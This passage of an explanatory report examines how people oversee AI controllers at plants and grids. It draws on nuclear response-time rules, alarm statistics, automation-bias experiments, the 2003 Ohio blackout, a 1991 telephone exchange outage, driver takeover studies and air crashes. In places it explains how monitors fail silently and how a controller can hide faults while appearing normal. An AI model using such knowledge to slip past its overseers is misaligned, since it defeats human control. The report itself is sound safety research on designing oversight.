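| At least once in 10 years of a reactor's operation | 5 minutes | 1 minute, plus 1 per manipulation | 7 minutes |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 minutes | 3 minutes, plus 1 per manipulation | 14 minutes |
| Less than once in 100 years | 20 minutes | 5 minutes, plus 1 per manipulation | 26 minutes |

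A manipulation is a single operation, such as turning one switch. The standard allowed four times as long to diagnose a rare event as a common one, and diagnosis makes up most of the total time in every row. A crew facing a new kind of software failure would belong in the bottom row at best.

The response time assumed in a safety analysis can depend more on the convention chosen than on the crew. Lee and colleagues compare the times assumed for a break in the letdown line, a pipe that draws cooling water out of the reactor circuit. For the American design on which the Korean plants were modelled, the NRC lets the owner assume that operators act after 10 minutes, while the Korean safety analyses assume they act only after 30. Lee and colleagues, who work for the engineering company KEPCO E&C, consider 30 minutes too cautious for common events, but they accept that somebody would first have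 to verify that the shorter times suit the Korean plants.

The NRC's own advisers distrusted the standard. The NRC's *Item B-17* records that the agency had been looking for a time criterion since 1978. To rank the issue's importance in 1982, its staff assumed that trained operators would fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, and that automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. The staff called the uncertainties very large.

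In 1995 the staff proposed to settle the question by endorsing the 1994 standard. The agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advised against it because the standard's technical basis was not available for review. The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without a new requirement. It cited better training and simulators, as well as emergency procedures that start from symptoms, such as a falling water level, so that a crew can respond before it knows the cause.

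The old intervals may also be inaccurate for digital controls, the NRC warns, because they were measured in control rooms with analogue ones. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking these times. The society reaffirmed it in October 2024.

### Testing the estimate on real crews

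The NRC requires more than a written estimate of how long an action takes. People who took no part in the analysis first check the estimate, for example with a walk-through or a mock-up of the controls. Then all of an operating plant's crews perform the action in real time on a simulator that reproduces their own control room. The crews' average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must be shorter than the time available. One slow crew can therefore disprove the claim that people have enough time, which is reasonable because nobody can choose who will be on duty during an accident. If the claim fails, the NRC suggests that the owner consider automating the action.

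Fires are harder to rehearse. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged the cables of both safety equipment and its backups, and the NRC later required barriers or distance between the two sets of cables. When a common barrier material was found in the early 1990s not to last as long in a fire as required, some plants relied instead on people going out to operate the equipment by hand, without getting the approval they needed. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) also told reactor owners that more plants had recently begun counting on operators in place of automatic actions.

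*Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852), a 2007 report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sets out how the agency's staff should judge the manual actions that plant operators take in response to a fire. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, even if it succeeds only once in three attempts. It is reliable only if different crews can do it repeatedly, under varying conditions, with a high rate of success. At least one established crew, picked at random, demonstrates the action in the plant. The plant's owner then adds time for what a drill cannot reproduce, such as smoke, a stiff handwheel, a locked door or a colleague who is at the far end of the site when the fire starts.

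In 2004, six experts worked through hypothetical fires to judge how much extra time is enough. In one, a fire threatens a cooling system with two halves, and the crew has to secure the half that still works. The table shows the time for each step in an assumed drill and the range of times the experts expected in a real fire.

| Step | Drill (minutes) | Real fire, per the experts (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
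| Detect and locate the fire | 5 | 5 |
| Two field operators reach the control room and get instructions | 3 | 3–5 |
| They walk to their positions and report by radio | 4 | 4–7 |
| Control room switches to the protected half | 1 | 1–2 |
| First operator opens three breakers so that valves cannot move | 3 | 4.5–6 |
| Second operator closes a valve by hand | 4 | 5–14 |
| First operator walks to another room and opens a pump breaker | 3 | 3–7 |
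| Control room checks the result | 1 | 1–2 |
| Total | 24 | 28–46 |

Execution in the control room takes one minute of the 24. Most of the rest is spent walking, talking and working by hand. The experts disagreed most about the hand-operated valve.

In a second version, the fire has already closed three valves when the operator arrives, so the crew also has to find and undo the damage. That adds 12 minutes to the drill. The experts expected the response, excluding the last two steps, to take 43 to 60 minutes in a real fire instead of 32.

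The panel concluded that the time available should be at least twice the time measured in a drill. The NRC published the factor of two as an illustration and does not require it. Like any expert judgement, it is fallible, and the six panel members' totals for the first fire differed by as much as 18 minutes. Analysts still depend on such judgements. For a Korean fire study, Choi, Kang and Jung (2024) interviewed operators for time information, although the NRC warns that operators can be optimistic about how quickly they would act.

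### When the digital controls themselves fail

A hidden software defect in a nuclear reactor's protection system closely resembles a failure in an AI controller. The protection system usually has several duplicate channels so that it still works if one fails, but such a defect could disable all of them together. NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) starts from the premise that engineers cannot fully test most digital systems or know every way they can fail. It therefore calls for ways to limit the effect of such a defect. One option is a different way of doing the same job, such as having a person do it.

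The owner must use the process described above to show that the action is feasible and reliable. The operator's displays and switches must also be unlikely to share the defect. The guidance gives the example of wiring a manual switch in downstream of the equipment that could fail, because the switch is useless if its command passes through the failed software. The NRC wants crews to rehearse a range of digital failures on the simulator, including faults in their own displays.

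The same test would rule out some manual modes at an AI-operated plant, such as a button on the AI system's own screen or a mode that needs the vendor's cloud service to be running.

### The chance of acting too late

The margin rule gives a yes or a no. Analysts who want a probability use a time-reliability curve, which describes how crews' response times spread around a typical value. Response times are lopsided, because no crew can finish in less than zero minutes but a few take very long. Analysts therefore often assume that the logarithm of the time follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The chance of acting too late is then

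P(too late) = 1 − Φ( ln(T_available / T_median) / σ )

T_median is the time within which half the crews succeed, and σ measures the spread between crews. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given value. With σ = 0.6, about two thirds of crews finish within a factor of 1.8 of the median, which is between 5.5 and 18 minutes if the median is 10 minutes.

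Suppose 30 minutes are available and the median crew takes 10. The ratio is 3, its natural logarithm is 1.10, and dividing by 0.6 gives 1.83. About 96.6 percent of a bell curve lies below 1.83, so a little over 3 percent of crews would act too late. The table repeats the calculation for two faster failures. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Time available | Median time required | ln(ratio) / σ, with σ = 0.6 | Chance of acting too late |
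|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.83 | About 3% |
| 90 seconds | 60 seconds | 0.68 | About 25% |
| 90 seconds | 10 minutes | −3.16 | Over 99% |

In the second row, a typical crew has half a minute to spare, but one crew in four fails to act in time. Training cannot solve the problem in the third row. Even if it halved the median time to 5 minutes, about 98 percent of crews would still be too late. Only automatic protection, or a change that slows the failure down, would help. Operators in Spain were in that position once the cascade of April 2025 had begun.

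The chance of acting too late depends heavily on σ. With 30 minutes available and a 10-minute median, it is about 1 in 8,000 at σ = 0.3 but 11 percent at σ = 0.9. This makes the fire panel's factor of two look less safe. If the drill time is the median, doubling it leaves about 12 percent of crews too late at σ = 0.6, and 1 percent at σ = 0.3. But the panel wanted owners to assume bad conditions in both the drill and the fire calculation, so its rule is safer than these percentages suggest.

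### Wrong diagnoses and unfamiliar failures

Critics object that the curve covers only crews that eventually reach the right diagnosis. A crew that misreads the situation may act quickly and do harm, or wait for a recovery that will not come. Extra time does not necessarily help such a crew. Suppose that one crew in ten never corrects a wrong diagnosis. In the 30-minute example, the chance of failure rises from about 3 percent to 13 percent. Doubling the time available to 60 minutes cuts the chance that the other crews act too late to about 0.1 percent, but the total chance of failure is still about 10 percent. ONR similarly tells inspectors that time may not be the main influence on how operators perform, and lists displays, procedures, training and working conditions as other influences.

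A second objection is that the data come from familiar failures. Serious reactor accidents are too rare to provide many response times, so analysts rely on simulators, where crews work through pre-programmed events, usually with written procedures. These events cannot include AI failures that nobody has thought of. ONR advises inspectors to treat claims of early action in severe accidents with considerable caution, partly because operators know such accidents only from exercises and from simulators with limited models.

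Given these objections, the curve is better evidence that people will fail than that they will succeed. If a quarter of crews would be late even with the right diagnosis, wrong diagnoses can only add to the failures. An owner can therefore use the formula to rule out relying on a human action, but needs other evidence to justify relying on one.

### What an owner would have to measure for an AI controller

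Engineers would need to calculate the time available separately for each kind of wrong output. They could connect a model of the plant to a controller that freezes, drifts slowly or issues the most harmful commands its limits allow, and record how long the plant takes to reach a dangerous state. They would also need to record when the first sign of trouble reaches the operators. A slow drift may take hours to cause harm but give operators no sign of trouble for most of that time.

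Measuring how quickly crews respond is harder, because shift teams would have to face failures without warning, at night-time staffing levels, and without knowing whether the AI system, a sensor or the equipment is at fault. The owner would record how long each team takes to correct the problem, and how many teams blame the wrong cause or intervene when the AI system is working properly. Procedures that start from symptoms might leave teams with less to diagnose. For example, a team at a water works could return to a known safe dose without finding out why the AI system set a different one.

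Operators of a single site will struggle to collect enough runs. If ten independent runs give a σ of 0.6, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.1. In the example with 30 minutes available, the chance of acting too late would then be between 0.3 and 16 percent, even if the median were known exactly. Operators of similar plants could pool their results, as in the 1984 measurements, but only if their controllers fail in similar ways and their crews have similar controls.

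The test results would also go out of date. The NRC expects reactor owners to keep monitoring credited actions because changes to equipment, procedures or training can make crews slower. A retrained AI model may also fail in new ways, even if nothing else in the control room changes. Repeating every test after every update would be impractical for a frequently updated system. The NRC already reviews changes to credited actions in proportion to their risk. An owner could treat updates the same way, repeating the tests only when a new model has more authority or behaves differently near the plant's limits.

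Little of this information is public. For example, K-water's figure of more than 30 minutes for adjusting the dose by the old method is a single number, with no indication of how much the time varies. It also covers a sudden change in the incoming water, not an AI failure, so it leaves out the time a team would need to realise that the software had gone wrong.

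## Noticing that an AI system has gone wrong

Noticing a failure can take longer than all the other steps of the response combined. On 14 August 2003, the alarms in an Ohio control room stopped working about 112 minutes before a blackout began to spread across north-eastern North America. The operators first told their computer staff about the problem 88 minutes after the alarms stopped. In September 1991, a Manhattan telephone exchange ran on its emergency batteries for about six hours, without its staff noticing, until the batteries died. Neither system used AI. The delay can last until the harm is done because nobody works on a fault until someone notices it.

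### Hits, misses and false alarms

People watching for failures must repeatedly decide whether a reading means trouble or ordinary variation. Psychologists call this signal detection. Raising an alarm during a real failure is a hit, staying silent during one is a miss, and raising an alarm when nothing is wrong is a false alarm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to people who oversee AI systems. These overseers must receive the right information in time, notice it, and interpret it correctly. The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar. Gaube, Langer and colleagues tried it on paper in four fields, including air traffic control, but did not measure whether it helps overseers catch more failures.

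Failures are much harder to notice when they are rare. In an invented example, an AI system at a water works sets a dose every five minutes, or roughly 100,000 doses a year, and one in 10,000 is wrong. A monitor flags 90 percent of the wrong doses and 1 percent of the correct ones, so each year it flags about nine wrong doses and about 1,000 correct ones.

| | Alarm | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 wrong doses | 9 hits | 1 miss |
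| 99,990 correct doses | About 1,000 false alarms | About 98,990 correct silences |

Only 9 of about 1,009 alarms are real, which is less than 1 percent. In general,

P(failure | alarm) = h·p / (h·p + f·(1 − p))

where p is the share of outputs that are wrong, h the share of wrong outputs that set off the alarm, and f the share of correct outputs that do so. When p is tiny, f decides the result, however good h is.

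The shift team would get about three false alarms a day and a real one every six weeks. A team that dismissed every alarm would be right 99 times in 100, so the habit is hard to train away. If the monitor's readings follow bell curves, raising the alarm threshold enough to cut false alarms from 1,000 a year to 10 would also cut the number of real failures detected from nine a year to between four and five. Real failures often last for many doses, so the monitor could wait for several suspicious readings in a row before raising an alarm, but the team would then hear about each failure later.

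### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation leaves people with a task they do badly. Designers automate what they can, so the operator's remaining job is mainly to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails, with manual skills that fade from lack of use.

Citing earlier vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Monitoring therefore has to be automated with an alarm, and somebody still has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

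Checking the computer's decisions is harder still, because a company installs the computer to weigh more factors than a person can, faster and more precisely. An operator cannot verify such decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so that operators notice the trend only when the equipment can no longer be controlled.

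The paper argues from process plants and cockpits and reports no new experiment. "Impossible" is too strong for some plants. Operators at a water works cannot recalculate a dose every five minutes, but they can measure how cloudy the water is after the dirt has settled. This check requires no knowledge of the model, but it can detect a wrong dose only after the dose has gone in.

### Complacency and automation bias

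People who work with a reliable system tend to check it less. Researchers call this complacency, and it leads operators to miss failures when no alarm sounds. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output and discount evidence against it, which leads operators to follow wrong advice.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on conventional automation, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher if the machine chose or carried out actions as well as collecting and analysing information, or if it did more of the work at any of these stages. The team ranked the results and calculated a correlation from −1 to +1, where +1 means that a measure rose with every increase in automation.

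| Measure | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance when people must take over after a breakdown | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 |

More automation made routine work better and easier but left people less able to cope with a breakdown. The trade-off was strongest in six experiments that compared a machine that only analyses information with one that also selects the action. In those experiments, the correlation between automation and performance was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. An AI that operates a plant also selects actions, so it is the riskier kind.

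These figures rest on limited evidence. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured how people coped after a breakdown, most participants were students, and the team singled out the group of six after seeing the data. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, because complex systems behave in ways that simple ones do not. The exact correlations should not guide control room design, but the direction of the effect agrees with Bainbridge's reasoning.

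#### Experiments with AI advice

Researchers have tested AI advice on a simulated formaldehyde plant, mainly to see whether it reduced the operators' workload and improved their responses. Medicine has better data on the effects of wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

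Warning people that an AI can be wrong may do little while they are using it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which participants classified patterns of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI system gave wrong advice on one kind of pattern. Participants without advice misclassified 4 percent of those patterns. Participants with advice misclassified 35 percent, or 32 percent if they had been warned about errors. The warning helped more in a later phase, when participants worked without the AI. Those who had been warned then misclassified 15 percent of these patterns, compared with 24 percent for those who had not.

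The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. In a control room, an override that takes six clicks and a written justification could likewise lead operators to correct fewer of an AI system's errors.

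Other studies are more encouraging. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. When experts did a task from their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. The mammogram experiment is an exception, because its participants were radiologists doing their usual kind of work.

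*Trustworthy AI* (2025) found that British air traffic controllers work safely with tools that are not fully dependable. They know from daily use and from colleagues where each tool goes wrong and how to work around it. This knowledge takes time to build, and retraining an AI model could make much of it obsolete at once.

### An Ohio control room without alarms

The Ohio control room of the utility FirstEnergy used conventional control software, which stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing a single alarm, according to *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. After that, no alarms reached the operators. The software had no separate alarm for such a failure, so the lack of alarms seemed normal.

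| Time | Event | Response at FirstEnergy |
|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility calls about a line that has tripped and reconnected | The operator has no alarm for it and dismisses the report |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | The main alarm server fails, then its backup | Automatic messages reach the computer staff, who do not tell the operators |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and trips | The operators do not know |
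| 15:08 | The computer staff restart the main server | Its self-checks show every process running, but the alarm function is still frozen |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more major lines hit trees and trip | Outside callers give information that conflicts with the operators' picture |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff about the alarms | They discuss a full restart and decide against it |
| About 16:06 | The cascade begins | |

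The control software was still collecting correct data on the grid. The operators could have found the lost lines by paging through their screens, but they saw no reason to look. Charts on the wall showed flat lines because the pens kept repeating the last valid measurement, and the investigators found no sign that anyone noticed. Several callers, including one from a nuclear plant, reported what looked like line trips. In the terms used by Gaube and colleagues, the operators received the information but misinterpreted it because they trusted their own screens more.

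The investigators' simulations showed that after the 15:05 trip, the grid could no longer survive the loss of certain other equipment, so the operators needed to act about an hour before the cascade. By 15:42, noticing the fault was less useful. A full restart would have temporarily disabled even more of the control software, and the operators considered the grid too precarious for that.

The regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided an independent check, but a tool there had also failed silently. An analyst had turned off the automatic trigger for a program that estimates the state of the grid, fixed a data problem, then forgotten to turn the trigger back on and gone to lunch. Staff noticed at about 14:40, but wrong data on another line then kept the program from working properly until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade. MISO also had too many warnings. At around 15:00, its analysis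 of possible failures listed several hundred violations, including some of FirstEnergy's.

### The exchange that ran on batteries

On 17 September 1991, at the local utility's request, AT&T switched its exchange at 33 Thomas Street in Manhattan from the public grid to its own generators. *How one Manhattan power room took down FAA air traffic control* (Horn, 2026) reconstructs what followed. At 10:10 a voltage spike tripped a badly adjusted relay. The relay disconnected the rectifiers, which convert alternating current into the direct current that telephone equipment needs. Batteries took over immediately at almost the normal voltage, and no calls dropped.

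Several warnings should have reached the staff. One indicator bulb had burned out, and somebody had clamped a bell so that it rang too softly to hear. Another alarm circuit lacked a metal strap, and nobody had checked it since June 1990. That circuit carried current only during a fault, so a broken circuit looked the same as a healthy power supply. A technician in the power room would still have seen a working alarm, but nobody went there until the evening shift. The people who normally watched the alarms were at a training session on a new alarm system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Ordered to Doublecheck Faulty Systems* (1991).

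At 16:40, controllers at New York's airports lost radar feeds, main radios and data links simultaneously. The failure cut 80 percent of the Federal Aviation Administration's telephone circuits. GAO's *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993) reports that airlines cancelled or delayed 1,174 flights, affecting 85,000 passengers, and that full service took more than seven hours to return. AT&T blamed its employees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Tells FCC of Its Plan to Avoid Outages in Future*. In its report, the Federal Communications Commission also blamed the power equipment, the alarm systems and the management. The commission's account is fairer because even more attentive staff could not have heard the muffled alarm bell.

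The batteries provided six hours for a repair, but they also prevented the loss of calls, the one symptom everybody would have noticed. A good AI controller can hide a fault in the same way if it compensates for a leaking valve or a failing pump until it has no room left to adjust.

### What is different about AI

In Ohio and Manhattan the alarms went silent, and a simple test would have revealed the fault. But an AI system can go wrong while every part of it appears to work, still producing a dose or a switching plan on time, in the usual format and within the usual range. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, and a learned model often fails without obvious signs. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) notes that models which help manage overloaded power lines can be sensitive to input errors too small for a person to notice, and that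 missing or wrong data can be common in real grids.

When an AI system drifts gradually, operators never see a sudden change. If a dosing model becomes half a percent less accurate each week, ordinary variation hides the weekly change, yet after six months the error is about 13 percent. A shift team that judges one output at a time can miss this drift even if it does its job perfectly. Gaube and colleagues point out that some warning signs appear only in aggregate or are spread over several components. They therefore want people other than the shift team to review the system's behaviour over days or weeks.

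Poor records make this review harder. The investigators in Ohio could reconstruct the afternoon almost minute by minute from computer logs and recorded telephone calls. According to the expert Wilden quotes, most utilities could not do this for an AI system. Without a record of the inputs, the model version and the output, engineers cannot tell whether an odd command was a single error or the start of a trend. Operators also never learn which of their suspicions were right, so their judgment does not improve.

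### Remedies and what they cost

Sensors that the AI system does not use are probably the most valuable addition, because they improve the trade-off between misses and false alarms. In the example of the 100,000 doses, suppose a second monitor with its own sensor is as good as the first and makes unrelated errors. If the alarm sounds only when both agree, false alarms fall from 1,000 a year to about 10, and the monitors still catch eight of the ten wrong doses. A single monitor with its threshold raised to give as few false alarms would catch fewer than five. These figures depend on the errors being unrelated, and two instruments in the same pipe may clog in the same flood. Extra sensors also need cleaning and calibration, and when two disagree, the team needs a third to tell which is right.

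Limits on an AI system's outputs are easy to add, but like the Simplex design, they let through wrong commands that look plausible. Limiting how fast a chemical dose may change catches some of these commands. If engineers set that limit too tight, it also blocks the fast change that a storm can require.

A plant can also compare the AI system with a simple model. At K-water's Hwaseong plant, software could compare each AI dose with the one in the old reference tables and report large differences. Averaging the differences over time can reveal drift. Suppose the daily difference normally varies around zero with a standard deviation of 5 percent, and an alarm sounds when it exceeds 15 percent. If the AI doses become 5 percent too low on average, this daily alarm would take about six weeks to sound. Engineers could set a second alarm to sound when the nine-day average exceeds 5 percent. It would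 cause no more false alarms per check and have at least an even chance of sounding within nine days. The plant would still need the daily alarm, because the nine-day alarm would be too slow for a sudden failure.

As Bainbridge's argument predicts, the comparison is hard to interpret when the water is unusual. The AI system and the tables will differ most then, and the AI system, which the plant bought because it does better than the tables, may be either at its most useful or badly wrong. The team has to decide whether to believe the AI system or the tables, perhaps by waiting for a laboratory test.

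Operators also need to know when the alarm system itself has failed. A common method is to send a regular test signal and trigger a warning if it doesn't arrive. The signal should travel all the way to the operator's screen, because in Ohio the server passed its own checks while the alarm function was frozen. Using a second AI system as the monitor is riskier. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) warns that a model given a narrow task can omit an unexpected hazard it would otherwise report, and that the people relying on it are poorly placed to notice the omission.

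Keeping people involved in choosing actions addresses the weakness that Onnasch's team found. GridOptions, an AI-advised tool for grid control rooms described in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), offers operators several plans to relieve overloaded lines and lets them choose. It works up to a day ahead, so they have time to compare the plans. A plant that adjusts its equipment every minute would lose most of the benefit of automation if operators had to choose each adjustment.

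Simulator tests that time a crew's response can also show whether the crew notices a failure at all. Researchers quoted in Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) argue that organisations should evaluate the algorithm and its users together, with good, mediocre and poor AI performance. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a test in which clinicians in a simulated ward receive some unsafe recommendations, and researchers record whether the clinicians reject them or call for senior help. An infrastructure operator could run a similar test in which the AI recommends wrong doses or switching plans, but would need simulator time and staff to cover the shifts. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it, so the errors should be planted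 only in a simulator.

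## Taking over control: evidence from pilots and drivers

After control room staff notice that an AI system is going wrong, someone has to take control back from it. Almost nobody has published measurements of how long this takes at a waterworks or on a power grid, but researchers have timed thousands of takeovers in cars, and air accident investigators have reconstructed a few in cockpits second by second. Most of these takeovers were from conventional automation or a scripted simulation of it, so the results apply to AI-operated infrastructure only by analogy.

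### The steps of a takeover

A person who takes over has to turn their attention to the task, work out what the equipment is doing, choose an action, carry it out, and keep adjusting until the equipment is stable. The waterworks in the table is an invented example.

| Step | Driver of a car | Operator at an AI-operated water works |
|---|---|---|
| Attention returns | Looks up from a phone at a warning tone | Leaves other work when an alarm sounds |
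| Picture of the situation | Looks at the road and the mirrors | Finds out the current dose, what the AI system has changed recently, and whether the sensors are right |
| Choice | Brake or change lanes | Hold the dose or return to an earlier one |
| Action | Presses the pedal | Switches the pump to manual and enters a dose |
| Stabilisation | Corrects until the car is steady in its lane | Samples the water and corrects until it is clear again |

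The steps overlap, and people often act before they fully understand the situation. Most driving studies measure the time until the driver acts. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually take this input to be a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal beyond 10 percent of its travel. This measure doesn't show whether the action was safe, so a driver who swerves into the next lane after one second would still have a very good takeover time.

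Drivers take much longer to stabilise the car. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) analysed 37 drivers in a motorway simulator with conventional cruise control and lane keeping. After the automation switched off, the drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car in its lane. They steered more steadily when the automation switched off every six minutes than when it switched off because they had looked away from the road for ten seconds. Merat and colleagues conclude that people regain control better if they expect to. But in the second condition the drivers were also distracted, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of surprise and inattention.

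Recordings from real roads also show danger continuing after the driver has intervened. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. About two thirds involved the car maker's own driver assistance. The rest involved openpilot, an open-source system that steers using a learned model, so part of this evidence concerns AI in control. All of the drivers were supposed to be watching the road.

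Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5 percent of these, the time to collision reached a lower point in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. The median conflict took 2.1 seconds to resolve, and about a quarter were unresolved after five seconds. This does not necessarily mean the drivers did anything wrong, because they mostly intervened when the gap was closing, and brakes need time to work.

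### How quickly drivers respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of takeover times. It combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. The studies reported 520 average times for different conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds overall.

Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model to estimate how much each condition matters. In its baseline case, the driver is looking at a mounted screen with both hands free, the car requests a takeover with a sound, no other traffic is involved, and the driver has about eight seconds to respond.

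| Condition | Estimated mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 seconds |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 seconds |
| Request without a sound | 2.66 seconds |
| Phone or other device in the hand | 2.71 seconds |
| Medium urgency (about 8 to 15 seconds available) | 2.75 seconds |
| Low urgency (15 seconds or more, or no collision in prospect) | 3.43 seconds |

Urgency had the largest effect. Drivers who had more time used more of it, to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so a slow response in a calm test does not show that a person can't respond quickly. Fast responses can also be unsafe. In several experiments, drivers under time pressure braked or steered dangerously hard. Holding a device slowed people down partly because they had to move their arms back to the controls, which in one experiment took longer than perceiving and understanding the warning.

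Practice sped up drivers' responses considerably, by about one second between the first and second takeovers in an experiment. Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, so the overall mean response time is probably too low for a first takeover. In a plant where the AI system rarely fails, almost every takeover would be the operator's first.

The average also hides the slowest people, who matter most for safety. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that 26 drivers in a simulator needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no urgency. Some drivers never respond, and studies usually leave them out of the mean. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to set a safe time limit.

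Liang and colleagues found that other researchers had suggested limits of 5 to 15 seconds. In ten studies that reported both a takeover time and a suggested limit, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average, and the limit gave them another 6 seconds, or two to three times the takeover time. That margin may still be too small. In eight of the ten studies, the suggested limit was at least as long as the longest one tested, so nobody knows whether drivers would have done better with more time. Liang and colleagues also warn that drivers may ignore a request that comes too early because it can look like a false alarm.

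Drivers in real cars have recorded faster times as well as slower ones. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Most of the drivers were trained testers whose job was to watch the road, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly people who have been doing something else would take over.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after its autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The plane, an Airbus A330, had conventional automation. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the flight computers rejected the readings and handed control to the two co-pilots in the cockpit. The captain had just left to rest. The times below come from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the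 BEA, the French air accident investigation agency.

| Time since disconnection | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Autopilot and automatic thrust disconnect | One co-pilot takes the controls and soon pulls the nose up |
| 0:11 | Nose rises steeply | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 0:31 | A correct speed returns to the left-hand display | Neither co-pilot mentions it |
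| 0:46 | Stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds | The co-pilot flying applies full thrust and keeps pulling up |
| 1:37 | Falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | The captain returns |
| About 2:12 | Nose comes down slightly; speed readings return and the stall warning restarts | The co-pilot flying has briefly pushed the nose down |
| 4:23 | Impact | |

The co-pilot announced that they had the controls as soon as the autopilot disconnected, so by the measure used for drivers, this takeover was almost immediate. But the co-pilot's first control movements created the emergency. The co-pilot pulled the nose up so far that the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The A330's flight controls would have kept it roughly level with only small corrections to stop it rolling.

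The crew had much less than four minutes to save the aircraft. Within the first minute, it left the range of speeds and angles in which it can fly safely. The BEA judged that once the aircraft had been falling for about half a minute, only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation could perhaps have saved it.

The cockpit displays and alarms did little to help the crew diagnose the problem. No message on the screens indicated that the airspeed was unreliable. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the co-pilot to fear flying too fast. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The stall warning stopped when the speed readings became too low for the computers to accept. Pushing the nose down was the right response, but it brought the readings and the warning back, so the crew could easily have concluded that it was making things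 worse.

Having a third pilot, the captain, did not help because the captain arrived after the aircraft had stalled. The captain had missed what happened and would have needed to question the co-pilots, but they said only that they had lost control and tried everything. The co-pilots had also stopped coordinating with each other. At one point each took over the controls without saying anything, and near the end both were moving their control sticks at the same time.

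The BEA studied earlier flights in which other A330 and A340 crews lost their airspeed readings in cruise. Almost every crew that heard a stall warning considered it irrelevant, and none carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. None of these flights crashed, so a crew can survive a wrong or incomplete diagnosis if the aircraft is stable and nobody disturbs it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and the four-second assumption

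Boeing's 737 MAX had conventional software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor and pushed the nose down repeatedly when that sensor gave false readings. Two aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, lists faulty assumptions about pilot response times among the causes.

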